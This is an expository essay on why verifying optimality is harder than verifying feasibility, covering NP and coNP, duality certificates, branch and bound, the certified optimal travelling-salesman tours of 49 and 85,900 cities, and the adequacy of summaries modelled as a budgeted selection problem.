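# Checking Feasibility, Checking Optimality, and Why a Summary's Adequacy Is Hard to Verify

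## What it means to check a candidate, and what a summary must do

An optimization problem asks for the best object of some kind, such as the shortest delivery round or the cheapest diet that meets a person's nutritional needs. Its constraints are the conditions an acceptable answer must satisfy, and its objective is a function that scores each possible answer. A candidate is a proposed answer. It is feasible if it satisfies every stated constraint, and optimal if it is feasible and scores at least as high as every other feasible candidate. Several candidates can tie for optimal, but optimality has no degrees. Jaffray (2024) remarks in *Certificates and Duality* that "more optimal" is ungrammatical in the mathematician's sense of the word.

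Checking that a candidate is optimal is often far harder than checking that it is feasible. Summaries seem to present a similar problem. A reader with the source at hand can check each statement in a summary against it. To judge whether the summary kept the right things, the reader has to consider everything it might have said instead. This now matters in practice because language models draft clinical notes in large numbers. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual check on those notes, an LLM judge, which is a second language model prompted to read the note beside the transcript of the consultation and flag problems.

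### A route and its rivals

Suppose a van driver has to visit nineteen addresses and return to the depot. A candidate is an order in which to visit them. To check whether a route is feasible, a dispatcher ticks off the nineteen addresses against the list. If the company also caps the round at 100 kilometres, the dispatcher adds up the legs and compares the total with the cap. These checks need only the route, the map and the list.

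Now suppose the driver claims that this is the shortest route. Measuring it isn't enough to verify the claim, because the dispatcher would also need to know that no other loop through the twenty places is shorter, and there are about 61 quadrillion loops, counting a loop and its reverse as one. But if a colleague produces a feasible route that is two kilometres shorter, the dispatcher can measure that one route and know the driver was wrong. A single object that refutes a claim is called a counterexample, and a counterexample to a claim of optimality is always a better feasible candidate.

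The difference shows in the logical form. Write $F(x)$ for "x is feasible" and $v(x)$ for the score of x (for routes, minus the length, so that shorter routes score higher). Then

$$\text{Optimal}(x) \iff F(x)\ \text{ and }\ \forall y\,\bigl(F(y) \Rightarrow v(y) \le v(x)\bigr).$$

The condition $F(x)$ mentions one object. The clause after it ranges over every rival $y$, including the ones nobody has thought of. Feasibility may contain an "every" of its own, since the route must reach every address, but that "every" runs down a list of nineteen and never leaves the route under inspection. For a feasible $x$, the denial of optimality is an existence claim:

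$$\exists y\,\bigl(F(y)\ \text{and}\ v(y) > v(x)\bigr).$$

Scoring a candidate, like checking its feasibility, involves only that candidate, so it does not by itself show that the candidate is optimal. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* lists tasks whose answers are much quicker to check than to find. For two of these, sudoku and crosswords, a grid that satisfies the constraints is correct and needs no further checking. Wei also counts the problem of finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven unit hexagons as easy to verify. A checker can quickly confirm that the eleven fit and measure the outer hexagon, which is enough to compare attempts and guide a computer search for better ones. But neither step gives any reason to think that a smaller hexagon is impossible.

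### Short evidence for yes and for no

A certificate is extra information that lets a checker confirm a claim with far less work than it took to establish. The completed sudoku grid is a certificate that the puzzle has a solution. Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the work they demand, uses certificates to define two of its main classes. Both classes contain yes-or-no questions and require a short certificate, meaning that its length is polynomial in the size of the problem. The time needed to check it must also be polynomial. A polynomial limit can grow like the square or cube of the number of stops, but it can't double with each stop added.

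NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every yes answer has a short certificate. "Is there a round trip of at most 100 kilometres?" is in NP because the trip itself is a certificate, which a checker can verify by adding up the legs. Finding such a trip may take enormous effort, but membership in NP depends only on the checking. If the answer is no, there is no obvious short certificate.

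coNP is the mirror image, the class of questions for which every no answer has a short certificate. "Is this route the shortest?" belongs here, since a shorter route proves the no. De Biasi (2014), in *Minimal TSP Tour is coNP-Complete*, gives a proof that this question is among the hardest in coNP, a result that Papadimitriou and Steiglitz had already published in 1977.

The classes NP and coNP match the two logical forms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a problem is in NP when its yes answers have the form "there is a short y such that a quick test succeeds", and in coNP when they have the form "for every short y, a quick test succeeds". The definition of optimality above fits the coNP pattern whenever candidates are short and a checker can quickly test the constraints and compute the score. Routes clearly meet these conditions,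 but the score is a problem for summaries.

The hardest coNP questions have short certificates for their yes answers only if NP and coNP are the same class. Most researchers believe the classes differ, but nobody has proved it.

A "for every" claim can still have a short certificate, however. In the encyclopedia's factoring example, the question is whether 91 has a divisor greater than 1 and no greater than 6. The answer is no, which is a claim about every number from 2 to 6. For numbers with several hundred digits, the corresponding list would be too long to check. But 91 is 7 times 13, and both factors are prime and greater than 6. Because a whole number has only one factorization into primes, this proves that 91 has no divisor from 2 to 6 without checking each one. Some optimization problems have a comparable shortcut called a dual bound, which is a proven limit on the value of every feasible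 candidate. Applegate, Bixby and colleagues (2008) recall a 1954 proof that certified a travelling salesman's tour as optimal with a bound equal to its length.

### Faithfulness and adequacy

*Automatic summarising* (Sparck Jones, 1998) defines a summary as a reduction of a source text made by selecting or generalizing what is important in it. A summary's content must therefore come from the source and be the part that matters.

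A summary is faithful if the source supports everything in it. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) defines a hallucinated summary as one that contains a span of words the input document does not support. Some of these spans misuse material from the document, as when a summary calls its subject a "former London mayor" using words that appear in the article, although the article does not support the description. Others add material from outside the document. In both cases, the unsupported words are in the summary, where a checker can point to them.

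Faithfulness therefore has the logical form of a feasibility condition, because it applies to every span of a single summary. The check ends when the checker reaches the last sentence, but it can still take a lot of work. Wei observes that fact-checking all the statements in an essay can take longer than writing it, and deciding whether a passage really supports a paraphrase takes judgement.

An empty summary passes this check, and one with few claims very nearly does. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (Santillana, 2026) shows that this problem arises in practice. The paper tested leading language models on 7,253 instances from 157 races, which, unlike ordinary documents, come with a complete record of the relevant facts. The most precise model had a precision (the share of its claims that the record supports) of 0.89, but it covered only 0.46 of the relevant facts and came last when the score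 combined precision with coverage.

A summary must also be adequate, meaning that it covers what matters in the source, given its length and purpose. The definition includes purpose because, as Sparck Jones insists, what a summary should be like depends on what people want it for. Sparck Jones gives the example of a service that summarizes book reviews for public librarians deciding what to buy. It is fairly easy to check that each summary carries the required administrative information. It is more important, but harder, to check whether librarians would make the same purchases after reading the summaries as after reading the full reviews, because someone would have to record and compare many independent decisions.

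A summary can fail by commission or omission. A commission is content that the summary adds or alters and that the source does not support, such as an allergy recorded in a clinical note when the patient never mentioned one. An omission is source content that the summary should have included but didn't. Comparing the two texts shows what is absent, but deciding whether an absence is an omission also requires a judgment about what the summary is for. Fox and colleagues built test notes by deleting facts that the transcript establishes. They say this measures whether a note retains the facts, which is a stricter standard than the adequacy of a clinical note, since a concise note can rightly leave some facts out.

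An omission leaves nothing in the summary to inspect. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) starts from this difficulty. Its method takes one designated fact from the source, such as a decision made at a meeting, and estimates whether a given summary covers it, which is a closed question. The paper reasonably leaves the choice of facts outside the method, but that choice depends on what the summary should include. To check whether anything is missing that ought to be there, a reader must first decide what to look for, a step that isn't needed when the question is only whether the summary mentions the deadline.

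A length limit makes a summary's adequacy even more like the optimality of the route. Suppose a reader complains that a summary, already at its limit, lacks some fact. Adding the fact means cutting something else, so the complaint is incomplete until the reader says what should go. The reader is then proposing an equally short summary that supposedly conveys more of what matters, which has the form of a counterexample to a claim of optimality. This suggests reading "this summary is adequate" as "no other faithful summary within the limit would serve this reader better", although it could also mean that the summary is good enough or covers a fixed list.

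If calling a summary adequate is an optimality claim, a better summary would refute it, and that summary might be short and easy to show. To confirm the claim, a checker would need either to search through the alternatives or to rely on some structure that makes the search unnecessary, as unique factorization does for divisors.

A dispatcher can get the distances between stops from a map, but there is no comparable source for the importance of facts. *A Simple Theoretical Model of Importance for Summarization* (2018) criticizes summarization research for mostly tuning systems to standard datasets and leaving importance undefined, and it proposes a formal definition. Sparck Jones had already found the same gap in manuals for professional abstracters, which tell them to go back over the source and check that they have its main points. Sparck Jones objects that this advice "assumes the capability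 we are trying to define". If an answer key were written in advance, much as Wei recommends for other tasks, checking a summary would only require ticking items off, but someone would still have to confirm that the key is right.

### Four facts and a word limit

In a small example, a source contains four facts. Each has a length in words and an importance weight, a number that measures how much the fact matters to the summary's intended reader. The example stipulates these weights to separate the search for the best summary from the problem of deciding what is important.

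| Fact | Length (words) | Importance weight |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 12 |
| B | 10 | 10 |
| C | 15 | 12 |
| D | 5 | 3 |

A summary consists of whole facts chosen from the table, and its length may not exceed a stated word limit. The objective is the total importance of the chosen facts. The set-up makes checking easier because the facts do not overlap, cannot be shortened by rewording, and have weights that everyone accepts. Since a summary can contain only facts from the source, it is always faithful, and the word limit is the only constraint to check.

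If the limit is 25 words, the candidate consisting of A and C is feasible, because its length is 10 + 15 = 25 words. Checking this requires only the two lengths and the limit, not the importance weights or any information about B or D.

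## Mathematical proof: when optimality has a short certificate and when it does not

The candidate containing A and C uses all 25 words allowed and is worth 12 + 12 = 24. With only four facts, a reader can check for a better selection by listing all sixteen. With forty facts, there are about a trillion selections, so a usable proof has to bound the value of every selection without checking each one. The standard way to do this is to assign a value to each word used.

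### A price on words

The method is easiest to see with a limit of 20 words. The candidate is now A and B, which together take exactly 20 words and have a total importance of 22. A fact's surplus is its importance minus a penalty of $p$ for each word it takes. When $p = 1$, A has a surplus of 2, because its importance is 12 and it takes 10 words. B has a surplus of 0, and C and D have negative surpluses.

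Write $w_i$ for the importance of fact $i$ and $l_i$ for its length. For any selection $S$, the total importance equals the total surplus plus the total cost:

$$\sum_{i \in S} w_i = \sum_{i \in S} (w_i - p\,l_i) + p \sum_{i \in S} l_i .$$

If $S$ stays within the limit $L$, its cost is at most $pL$. Its surplus is at most the sum of all the positive surpluses in the source, because leaving out a fact with a positive surplus lowers the total, and so does including a fact with a negative one. Therefore

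$$\sum_{i \in S} w_i \;\le\; pL + \sum_{i} \max(0,\; w_i - p\,l_i).$$

This inequality is an instance of weak duality. Its right-hand side does not depend on $S$, so a single calculation bounds the value of every selection. At $L = 20$ and $p = 1$ the bound is 20 + 2 = 22. A and B reach 22, which proves them optimal. The certificate is the single number $p = 1$, and to use it a checker computes four surpluses and adds up the positive ones. With forty facts, the checker would compute forty surpluses instead of comparing a trillion selections.

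The checker doesn't need to know where the price came from, because the inequality holds for every nonnegative price. A badly chosen price can weaken the bound but can't make it false. At $p = 0$, for instance, the bound is 37, the importance of the entire source, which is correct but too weak to be useful here.

### Linear programs

The price argument works whenever the objective and the constraints are weighted sums of the variables. If the variables can also take fractional values, the problem is a linear program. The summary example becomes one if a summary may include a fraction $x_i$ of each fact, at the same fraction of its length and importance:

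$$\max \sum_i w_i x_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i l_i x_i \le L, \qquad 0 \le x_i \le 1 .$$

Every linear program has a companion problem, its dual, which asks for the prices that make the bound as tight as possible. Here the dual is

$$\min_{p \ge 0} \Bigl( pL + \sum_i \max(0,\; w_i - p\,l_i) \Bigr).$$

Each constraint has its own dual variable. In the example, $p$ is the dual variable for the word limit, and a fact's positive surplus is the dual variable for the rule that a summary can include the fact at most once.

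Weak duality means that no solution of the original problem is worth more than the bound from any set of prices. Linear programs also have strong duality, which means that whenever both problems have feasible solutions, their optimal values are equal. Some set of prices therefore gives a bound equal to the value of the best solution. At least one such set consists of fractions of manageable length, so the solution and these prices together form a short certificate of optimality.

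Manyem and Ugon (2011), in *Computational Complexity, NP Completeness and Optimization Duality*, relate this to the classes NP and coNP. Consider the question of whether a linear program has a solution worth at least $K$. If it does, that solution certifies the answer yes, and if it doesn't, a set of prices with a bound below $K$ certifies the answer no. The question is therefore in both NP and coNP. According to Manyem and Ugon, researchers in the mid-1970s expected linear programs to have a fast algorithm because of strong duality, and Khachiyan then published one, the ellipsoid algorithm. A checker today could solve the problem again, but checking the prices takes only arithmetic and doesn't require trusting anyone's software.

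### When facts must be whole

Now raise the limit back to 25 words. With fractions allowed, the best policy is to take facts in order of importance per word, which is 1.2 for A, 1.0 for B, 0.8 for C and 0.6 for D. A and B use 20 words, and the remaining five words hold a third of C, worth 4. The total is 26. A price of 0.8, which is C's importance per word, gives a bound of the same value:

| Fact | Importance | Cost at $p = 1$ | Positive surplus | Cost at $p = 0.8$ | Positive surplus |
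|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 10 | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| B | 10 | 10 | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| C | 12 | 15 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| D | 3 | 5 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Bound | | | 20 + 2 = 22 (limit 20) | | 20 + 6 = 26 (limit 25) |

The fractional solution reaches 26, so no price can give an upper bound below 26. A price of 0.6 gives 28, and a price of 1 gives 27.

However, the summary can't include a third of a fact. The best selection of whole facts is A, B and D, which takes 25 words and is worth 25. This disproves any claim that A and C, worth 24, is optimal. But the bound of 26 doesn't prove that A, B and D is optimal, because it doesn't rule out a selection worth 26. The difference between the best fractional value and the best value using whole facts is the integrality gap, and no choice of price can remove it.

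Splitting the problem into cases can. Every selection either includes C or leaves it out:

- If it includes C, it has 12 units of importance from C and 10 words left for A, B and D. At a price of 1, those 10 words and the surplus of A add at most 10 + 2, so the bound is 24.
- If it leaves C out, the remaining facts are together worth 12 + 10 + 3 = 25. That is the bound at a price of 0.

In both cases the value is at most 25, which proves A, B and D optimal. The certificate now consists of one split and two prices. The general method, branch and bound, splits the candidates into cases, computes a bound for each, and splits again any case whose bound is too weak. The cases form a tree, and its leaves, the final cases, together cover every candidate.

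Modern software produces certificates made up of the same kinds of step for integer programs, which are linear programs with some or all variables restricted to whole numbers. *Safe and Verified Gomory Mixed Integer Cuts in a Rational MIP Framework* (2023) explains that this software is too large and complicated to prove correct in general, so it is more realistic to produce, for each solved problem, a proof that an independent program can check. *Verifying Integer Programming Results* (2016) provides a file format for these proofs and a program to check them. The format permits only three kinds of step: adding up multiples of constraints, splitting into cases, and rounding a limit down when everything on the other side of the inequality is a whole number.

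### Trees that grow exponentially

One split was enough for four facts. But each level of splitting can double the number of cases, and a tree that splits on all $n$ facts has $2^n$ leaves, one for each selection. The method saves work only if the bounds close most branches early.

Sometimes the bounds close none of the branches. Suppose there are 41 facts, each two words long and worth 2, and the limit is 41 words. Twenty facts fit, with a total value of 40. If fractions are allowed, twenty and a half facts fit, with a value of 41. After any twenty facts have been marked in or out, the 21 undecided facts contain 42 words, enough to fill the remaining space exactly, so the bound is still 41. Every branch therefore needs at least one more split, whatever the order of the decisions, and the finished tree has more than two million leaves. Adding two more facts and raising the limit by two words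 doubles the minimum number of leaves.

The example follows a pattern due to Jeroslow. *Lower Bounds on the Size of General Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2021) credits Jeroslow and Chvátal with integer programs for which every tree of this simple kind has exponential size. Yet the claim about the 41 facts has a very short proof. Twice the number of chosen facts is at most 41, so the number is at most 20.5 and, being whole, at most 20. This inference is the rounding step in the certificate format. A more flexible split would also prove the claim. Either the summary has at most 20 facts, so its value is at most 40, or it has at least 21, which don't fit.

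According to *Lower bound on size of branch-and-bound trees for solving lot-sizing problem* (2021), Jeroslow's and Chvátal's examples all have trees of polynomial size when splits may use general conditions of this sort. General splits have their own hard cases, such as the cross-polytope, a region in $n$ dimensions that contains no whole-number point. Proving this by branching takes at least $2^n/n$ leaves, but the region's description already lists $2^n$ inequalities, so the proof is not long compared with the problem. *Sub-Exponential Lower Bounds for Branch-and-Bound with General Disjunctions via Interpolation* (2023) notes that all previous results had some such caveat, and that nobody had proved even a lower bound that grows faster than linearly with the length of the problem.

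Before the 2021 lower bounds, the same researchers had shown that, for certain classes of random integer programs, even the simple tree has polynomial size with good probability. The lower bounds also apply only to proofs by trees, so they leave open whether some other kind of certificate is always short.

### Checking that a tour is the shortest

For the travelling salesman problem, one result covers every kind of certificate, although it depends on an unproved belief. It comes from *On the Complexity of Local Search for the Traveling Salesman Problem* (Papadimitriou and Steiglitz, 1977), which starts by asking whether a network of towns and roads has a round trip that visits every town exactly once using only existing roads. This question is NP-complete, meaning that it is in NP and every other question in NP translates quickly into it. Papadimitriou and Steiglitz show that it stays NP-complete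 even when we are given a one-way route through all the towns, with no road joining its two ends.

Let the distance between two towns be 1 if a road joins them and 2 otherwise. With $n$ towns, the one-way route uses $n - 1$ roads, and closing it into a loop adds a link of length 2, so the resulting tour has length $n + 1$. A shorter tour must have length $n$ and consist entirely of roads, so one exists exactly when the network has a round trip by road through every town. Deciding whether a shorter tour exists is therefore NP-complete, and deciding whether the given tour is the shortest is coNP-complete.

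De Biasi reaches the same conclusion from logic, starting with a formula made of clauses that each list three alternatives, at least one of which must hold. Deciding whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause is also NP-complete. De Biasi adds a dummy variable $z$ to every clause as a fourth alternative, so that setting $z$ to true satisfies the whole formula. A standard construction then turns the extended formula into a map. On this map, satisfying the formula with $z$ true gives a tour that is easy to write down but has to cross one particular link of length 2, while its other links have length 1. A shorter tour has to avoid that link, which requires satisfying the formula with $z$ false, and therefore satisfying the original formula. Proving that the easy tour is shortest thus means proving that no assignment satisfies the original formula.

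If every shortest tour had a short certificate of being shortest, this translation implies that NP and coNP would be equal. For any formula that no assignment satisfies, De Biasi's recipe quickly produces a map and a tour, and the tour's certificate would be a short proof that the formula is unsatisfiable. Every question in coNP can be quickly translated into whether some formula is unsatisfiable, so each would have short certificates for yes as well as for no. The same argument with yes and no exchanged shows that this would also hold for every question in NP.

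In *On the Complexity of Inverse Mixed Integer Linear Optimization*, Bulut and Ralphs (2021) consider the problem of deciding whether the best value of an integer program is exactly $K$. This requires that some solution reaches $K$, which is an NP condition, and that no solution exceeds it, which is a coNP condition. The problem is complete for DP, the class of problems that combine one condition of each kind. They observe that most solving methods build evidence for the two conditions separately and stop when the value of the best solution equals the best bound.

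All these results are about the worst case. If NP and coNP differ, no single scheme provides short certificates for every instance, but one particular tour may still have a short proof of optimality. The proofs use artificial maps whose distances encode networks or logical formulas. An ordinary road map may be much easier, but the only way to find out is to try to prove a tour on it optimal.

### Forty-nine cities by hand

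Dantzig, Fulkerson and Johnson (1954), in *Solution of a Large-Scale Traveling-Salesman Problem*, tried to prove that a tour of 49 cities, one in each of the 48 states at the time plus Washington, D.C., was the shortest possible. They needed a lower bound on the length of every tour, and they obtained one by assigning numbers to the cities.

Their first illustration is five cities at the corners of a regular pentagon with sides of length 1. Each city is given the number ½. The numbers of any two cities add up to 1, which is the distance between neighbouring cities and less than the distance between cities on a diagonal, about 1.6. So every leg of a tour is at least as long as the sum of the numbers at its ends. A tour has two legs at every city, so adding up these sums counts each city's number twice, and the tour's length is at least 2 × 5 × ½ = 5. The tour around the edge has length 5,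 so it is the shortest.

This argument uses only the fact that two legs of a tour meet at each city, which is also true of some arrangements that are not tours. In another five-city example from Dantzig and colleagues, the best tour has length 32, but a triangle through three of the cities plus a trip back and forth between the other two has a total length of 28. As long as the rules allow this arrangement, no set of prices can prove a bound above 28. They therefore added a rule against using the link between those two cities twice. With a price for the new rule, the bound rose to 32, which proved the tour optimal. Conditions of this kind, which exclude closed loops through only some of the cities, became standard in later work.

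Dantzig and colleagues reduced the 49-city problem to 42 cities, because the shortest road from Washington to Boston in their atlas already passed through seven of the others. Requiring two legs at each city gave 42 equations. They added 25 more relations, of which 23 exclude loops and two remove fractional solutions that satisfied all the loop conditions. One such fractional solution had a length of 698, just below the 699 of their tour (in rescaled units; the tour is about 12,345 miles long). Assigning a multiplier to each of the 67 relations gave a lower bound of 698½. All the distances in their table are whole numbers, so no tour is shorter than 699, and a patient reader can check the proof with pencil and paper.

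There are about $1.7 \times 10^{49}$ tours of 42 cities, and the three researchers thought a complete list of the linear conditions describing them would also be astronomically long. They were surprised at how few of these conditions they needed for any particular problem. The theory did not guarantee this, and they acknowledged that they had left almost every theoretical question about the problem unanswered.

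### 85,900 cities by computer

The same strategy, with branching added, eventually worked for a problem about two thousand times larger, the largest in a standard test collection. *Certification of an optimal TSP tour through 85,900 cities* (Applegate, Bixby and colleagues, 2009) describes the proof.

Researchers searched for the tour with heuristics, which are methods that look for good answers without guaranteeing the best. The history kept by Applegate and colleagues lists fifteen successive record tours between June 1991 and May 2004. Each new record was shorter than the last, which proved that the earlier tour was not optimal. The tour of December 2003 was only 370 units too long, on a length of more than 142 million. Keld Helsgaun found the fifteenth record in May 2004 with a program called LKH. Its length was 142,382,641, and it was optimal, but nobody could tell this from the tour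 itself.

The computation that solved pla85900 ran from February 2005 to April 2006 on clusters of otherwise idle machines, according to the University of Waterloo's *CPU Time Used in the Solution of pla85900*. A single processor of the day would have needed about 136 years. Few people could repeat that computation, so Applegate and colleagues also produced a certificate and a program to check it.

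The certificate contains the tour, the tree of cases, the inequalities that every tour satisfies, and a set of dual values for each leaf. For every leaf, the checking program computes a bound from the dual values and confirms that it exceeds 142,382,640. Since all lengths are whole numbers, this rules out any shorter tour. The program has 6,646 lines and doesn't solve any linear programs, because the dual values are already in the 32.2-megabyte file.

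Checking it took about 569 hours on one processor. That is a long time, though it is roughly two thousand times less than the original computation. The breakdown of those hours is instructive:

| Task | Time |
|---|---|
| Matching inequalities to known types | 1.8 seconds |
| Validating 826 remaining inequalities | 568.5 hours |
| Eliminating links that no better tour could use | about 24 minutes |
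| Computing the bounds at the leaves | 69.9 seconds |

The arithmetic with prices, which corresponds to the four surpluses in the summary example, took just over a minute. Nearly all the remaining time went into checking that the inequalities were true. A price bound is valid only if every tour satisfies the inequalities that have prices, which is another claim about all tours. This was easy to check for 17,135 of the 18,312 inequalities, because they match types for which mathematicians have general proofs. The software had generated the others during the search, and they matched no known type. The researchers reduced each of these to a much smaller travelling salesman problem, but the slowest of the 826 still took 39.6 hours to validate.

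The researchers saved some of this time by making the file longer. Five further inequalities had each needed more than 100 hours in early runs, so the researchers stored separate proofs for them in the file. They could have done the same for others, but the file would have grown considerably, because some of the small problems have very large trees. The length of a certificate therefore has to be judged together with the time needed to check it. The certificate for the 49 cities is short and quick to check, but Applegate and colleagues say that nobody can produce such a short, hand-checkable proof for problems as large as theirs.

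However, a larger problem can take less computation to prove optimal. The largest road-map problem with a proven solution is a walking tour of 81,998 bars in South Korea, described in the University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea*. Helsgaun received the table of walking times on 10 December 2024 and found the optimal tour, which takes 15,386,177 seconds, the next day. Proving that no tour is faster took until March 2025. The University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation* reports a total of about 44 CPU years and a search tree of 2,121 subproblems. A smaller tour of 49,603 historic sites in the United States, solved in 2016, needed 231 CPU years and 830,505 subproblems.

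The Korean computation did far more work on each subproblem to get stronger bounds, which probably explains much of the difference. But the team says the method may simply have been lucky with this map, and a single run can't rule that out.

### Proofs that a candidate is nearly best

A bound is useful even when it is slightly above the candidate's value. If no summary is worth more than $U$, a summary worth $v$ has at least $v/U$ of the best possible value, even if nobody knows the best summary. In the example with 25 words, the price of 0.8 shows that nothing is worth more than 26. Selecting A and C, worth 24, is therefore at least 92% as good as the best, and selecting A, B and D is at least 96% as good. These guarantees need one price and no branching. Dantzig and colleagues' 1954 paper already included a procedure for estimating how far a candidate is from optimal.

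For the 85,900 cities, the inequalities and dual values that apply before any splitting into cases give a lower bound of 142,381,678.19. Helsgaun's tour is less than 1,000 units longer, so this part of the certificate alone proves that the tour is within about 0.0007% of optimal. The tree of cases was needed only to close the remaining gap. Omitting the tree would not have saved much checking time, because the bound already relies on the 826 inequalities that are slow to check. Leaving those out and computing new dual values for the rest would give a weaker guarantee, with a certificate that takes roughly half an hour to check.

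For some problems, we have only a guarantee of this kind. The University of Waterloo's *World TSP* reports a tour of places all over the world that is at most 0.0471% longer than the shortest possible tour, a bound that dates from 2007. The tour may be optimal or there may be a slightly shorter one, but for most practical purposes it doesn't matter which.

Near-optimality isn't always easier to certify, though. Papadimitriou and Steiglitz prove that, when distances can be arbitrary numbers, deciding whether a tour exceeds the optimum by more than a chosen percentage is NP-complete, however large the percentage. The proof reuses their network of roads but makes the missing links very long, and the given tour uses one of them. If the network has a round trip, a tour without missing links exists and the given tour is far too long. If it has none, the given tour is optimal. A rough bound is therefore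 no easier to certify than optimality in these cases, and a short certificate of "within 50% of the best" for every such tour would again make NP and coNP equal.

Their result depends on distances that no real map would have. On a map, going directly from one town to another is never longer than going through a third, a property called the triangle inequality. Papadimitriou and Steiglitz point out that, with this assumption, fast algorithms can guarantee a tour at most twice as long as the shortest, or at most 50% longer with a better method. The factor of two comes from the shortest network connecting all the towns, which a fast algorithm can find. This network is no longer than the shortest tour, because removing one leg from that tour leaves a network that still connects all the towns. Travelling every link of the shortest network twice gives a round trip of double its length, and skipping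 towns already visited never makes the trip longer. The network is therefore a certificate that the resulting tour is at most twice as long as the shortest.

All these guarantees hold only for the numbers used to calculate them. If the summary's reader values fact C at 18 instead of 12, the price of 0.8 still gives a valid bound for 25 words, but the bound rises to 32. The selection of A, B and D, which was optimal under the original values, is still worth 25, while A and C together are now worth 30. The earlier proof remains correct, but only for a reader with the original values.

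## Formal models: the best summary when importance is known

The four-fact example is a small version of a problem that researchers in the 2000s posed for real documents. Their systems were extractive, meaning they built a summary from whole sentences of the source, often a set of news articles about one event. A system scored pieces of content and looked for the sentences with the highest total score within a length limit. *Multi-Document Summarization by Maximizing Informative Content-Words* (2007), for example, scores each word by its frequency and position, then looks for the set of sentences whose word scores have the largest sum.

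Current language models write new sentences rather than selecting existing ones, and they have no explicit list of candidates or objective. The older models are still useful here because their importance weights are explicit, so "no better summary fits" is an exact claim that a checker can try to prove.

### Counting repeated content once

Ten articles about an earthquake may all give the death toll, but a summary gains nothing by giving it twice. The value of a sentence therefore depends on which other sentences the summary contains. McDonald, in *A Study of Global Inference Algorithms in Multi-Document Summarization*, handles this with a relevance score for each sentence and a redundancy score for each pair. The score of a summary $S$ is

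$$\sum_{i \in S} \text{Rel}(i) \;-\; \sum_{i<j \,\in\, S} \text{Red}(i,j).$$

Subtracting redundancy pair by pair can undervalue a summary when more than two sentences overlap. Suppose three sentences all state the same fact, worth 5, and the redundancy of a pair is the value the two sentences share. The relevance scores add up to 15, and so do the redundancies of the three pairs, so the summary scores 0 even though it conveys a fact worth 5.

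Gillick and Favre (2009), in *A Scalable Global Model for Summarization*, avoid this by attaching the weights to concepts, which are units of content smaller than a sentence. In their integer program, $c_i$ is 1 if the summary contains concept $i$, and $s_j$ is 1 if it contains sentence $j$. The constant $o_{ij}$ is 1 if sentence $j$ contains concept $i$. With $w_i$ for the weight of a concept, $l_j$ for the length of a sentence and $L$ for the limit, the program is

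$$\max \sum_i w_i c_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j l_j s_j \le L, \qquad o_{ij}s_j \le c_i, \qquad c_i \le \sum_j o_{ij}s_j, \qquad c_i, s_j \in \{0,1\}.$$

The condition $o_{ij}s_j \le c_i$ means choosing a sentence also selects all its concepts. The next condition means a concept counts only if some chosen sentence contains it. Because $c_i$ can't exceed 1, a concept's weight counts only once, however many chosen sentences repeat it.

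The effect appears in an example where facts A, B, C and D keep their original weights of 12, 10, 12 and 3 and are spread over overlapping sentences. The source also has ten minor facts, each in its own sentence.

| Sentence | Facts | Words | Value alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B | 15 | 22 |
| 2 | A, C | 15 | 24 |
| 3 | B | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | C | 10 | 12 |
| 5 | A, D | 10 | 15 |
| 6 to 15 | one minor fact each | 10 each | 1 each |

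With a limit of 25 words, no selection is worth more than sentences 2 and 3, which convey A, B and C for a total of 34. The separate values of sentences 2 and 5 add up to 39, but both contain A, which counts only once, so together they are worth 27.

Overlap also makes the problem harder. If all sentences had the same length and shared no concepts, the best summary would consist of the most valuable sentences. When sentences share concepts, the task becomes maximum coverage, in which we treat each sentence as a set of concepts and choose a limited number of sets so that their union is as large as possible. Maximum coverage is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in NP.

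Unequal sentence lengths also make the problem hard. Gillick and Favre point out that even when no concepts overlap, the program is still the knapsack problem of choosing the most valuable items that fit in a container, which is also NP-hard. McDonald notes that this matters little for summaries. A standard method solves the knapsack problem in a number of steps proportional to the length limit times the number of sentences, and the limit is only a few hundred words. However, when the score accounts for redundancy, the same method may miss the best summary.

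### A bound from any summary

In the table, sentence 1 adds 22 to an empty summary, 10 to a summary that already contains sentence 2, and nothing to one that contains sentences 2 and 3. Write $f(S)$ for the value of a summary and $f(v \mid S)$ for the gain from adding sentence $v$ to it. A function is submodular if the gain from adding something never increases as the set grows:

$$f(v \mid A) \ge f(v \mid B) \quad \text{whenever } A \subseteq B \text{ and } v \notin B.$$

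Lin and Bilmes (2011), in *A Class of Submodular Functions for Document Summarization*, observe that concept coverage has this property of diminishing returns, as do several other objectives that earlier researchers had used, apparently without noticing it. They design their own objective to have it too. One part rewards similarity to each sentence of the source, but only up to a threshold, so that a summary can't score well by covering one passage repeatedly. The other part sorts the source's sentences into clusters and takes the square root of the total reward from each cluster. If a summary already has a sentence with a reward of 4, adding one with a reward of 9 from the same cluster raises the score by $\sqrt{13} - 2$, or about 1.6, while adding one with a reward of 4 from a new cluster raises it by 2.

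Diminishing returns let a checker calculate a limit on the value of every rival. Let $S$ be the summary to be checked and $O$ the best summary, which nobody knows. Then

$$f(O) \;\le\; f(O \cup S) \;\le\; f(S) + \sum_{v \in O \setminus S} f(v \mid S) \;\le\; f(S) + \Delta(S).$$

The first inequality holds because adding sentences never lowers the value. The second follows from diminishing returns, since the sentences of $O$ together can't add more than the sum of what each would add to $S$ separately. The last holds because $\Delta(S)$ is the largest total of separate gains possible within $L$ words, and the sentences of $O$ also fit within that limit. The checker can calculate $\Delta(S)$ the same way as the best value with fractional facts, using gains in place of weights. *Revisiting Modified Greedy Algorithm for Monotone Submodular Maximization with a Knapsack Constraint* (Tang, Tang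 and colleagues, 2020) gives this derivation and credits an earlier form of the bound to Leskovec and colleagues.

The summary made of sentences 2 and 3 has a value of 34. Adding sentence 1 or 4 would gain nothing, sentence 5 would add 3 for fact D, and each minor sentence would add 1. The best use of 25 words is sentence 5 and one and a half minor sentences, for a gain of 4.5. The bound is therefore 38.5, and since all the values are whole numbers, no summary within the limit can have a value above 38. This proves that the summary is at least 89% as good as the best one.

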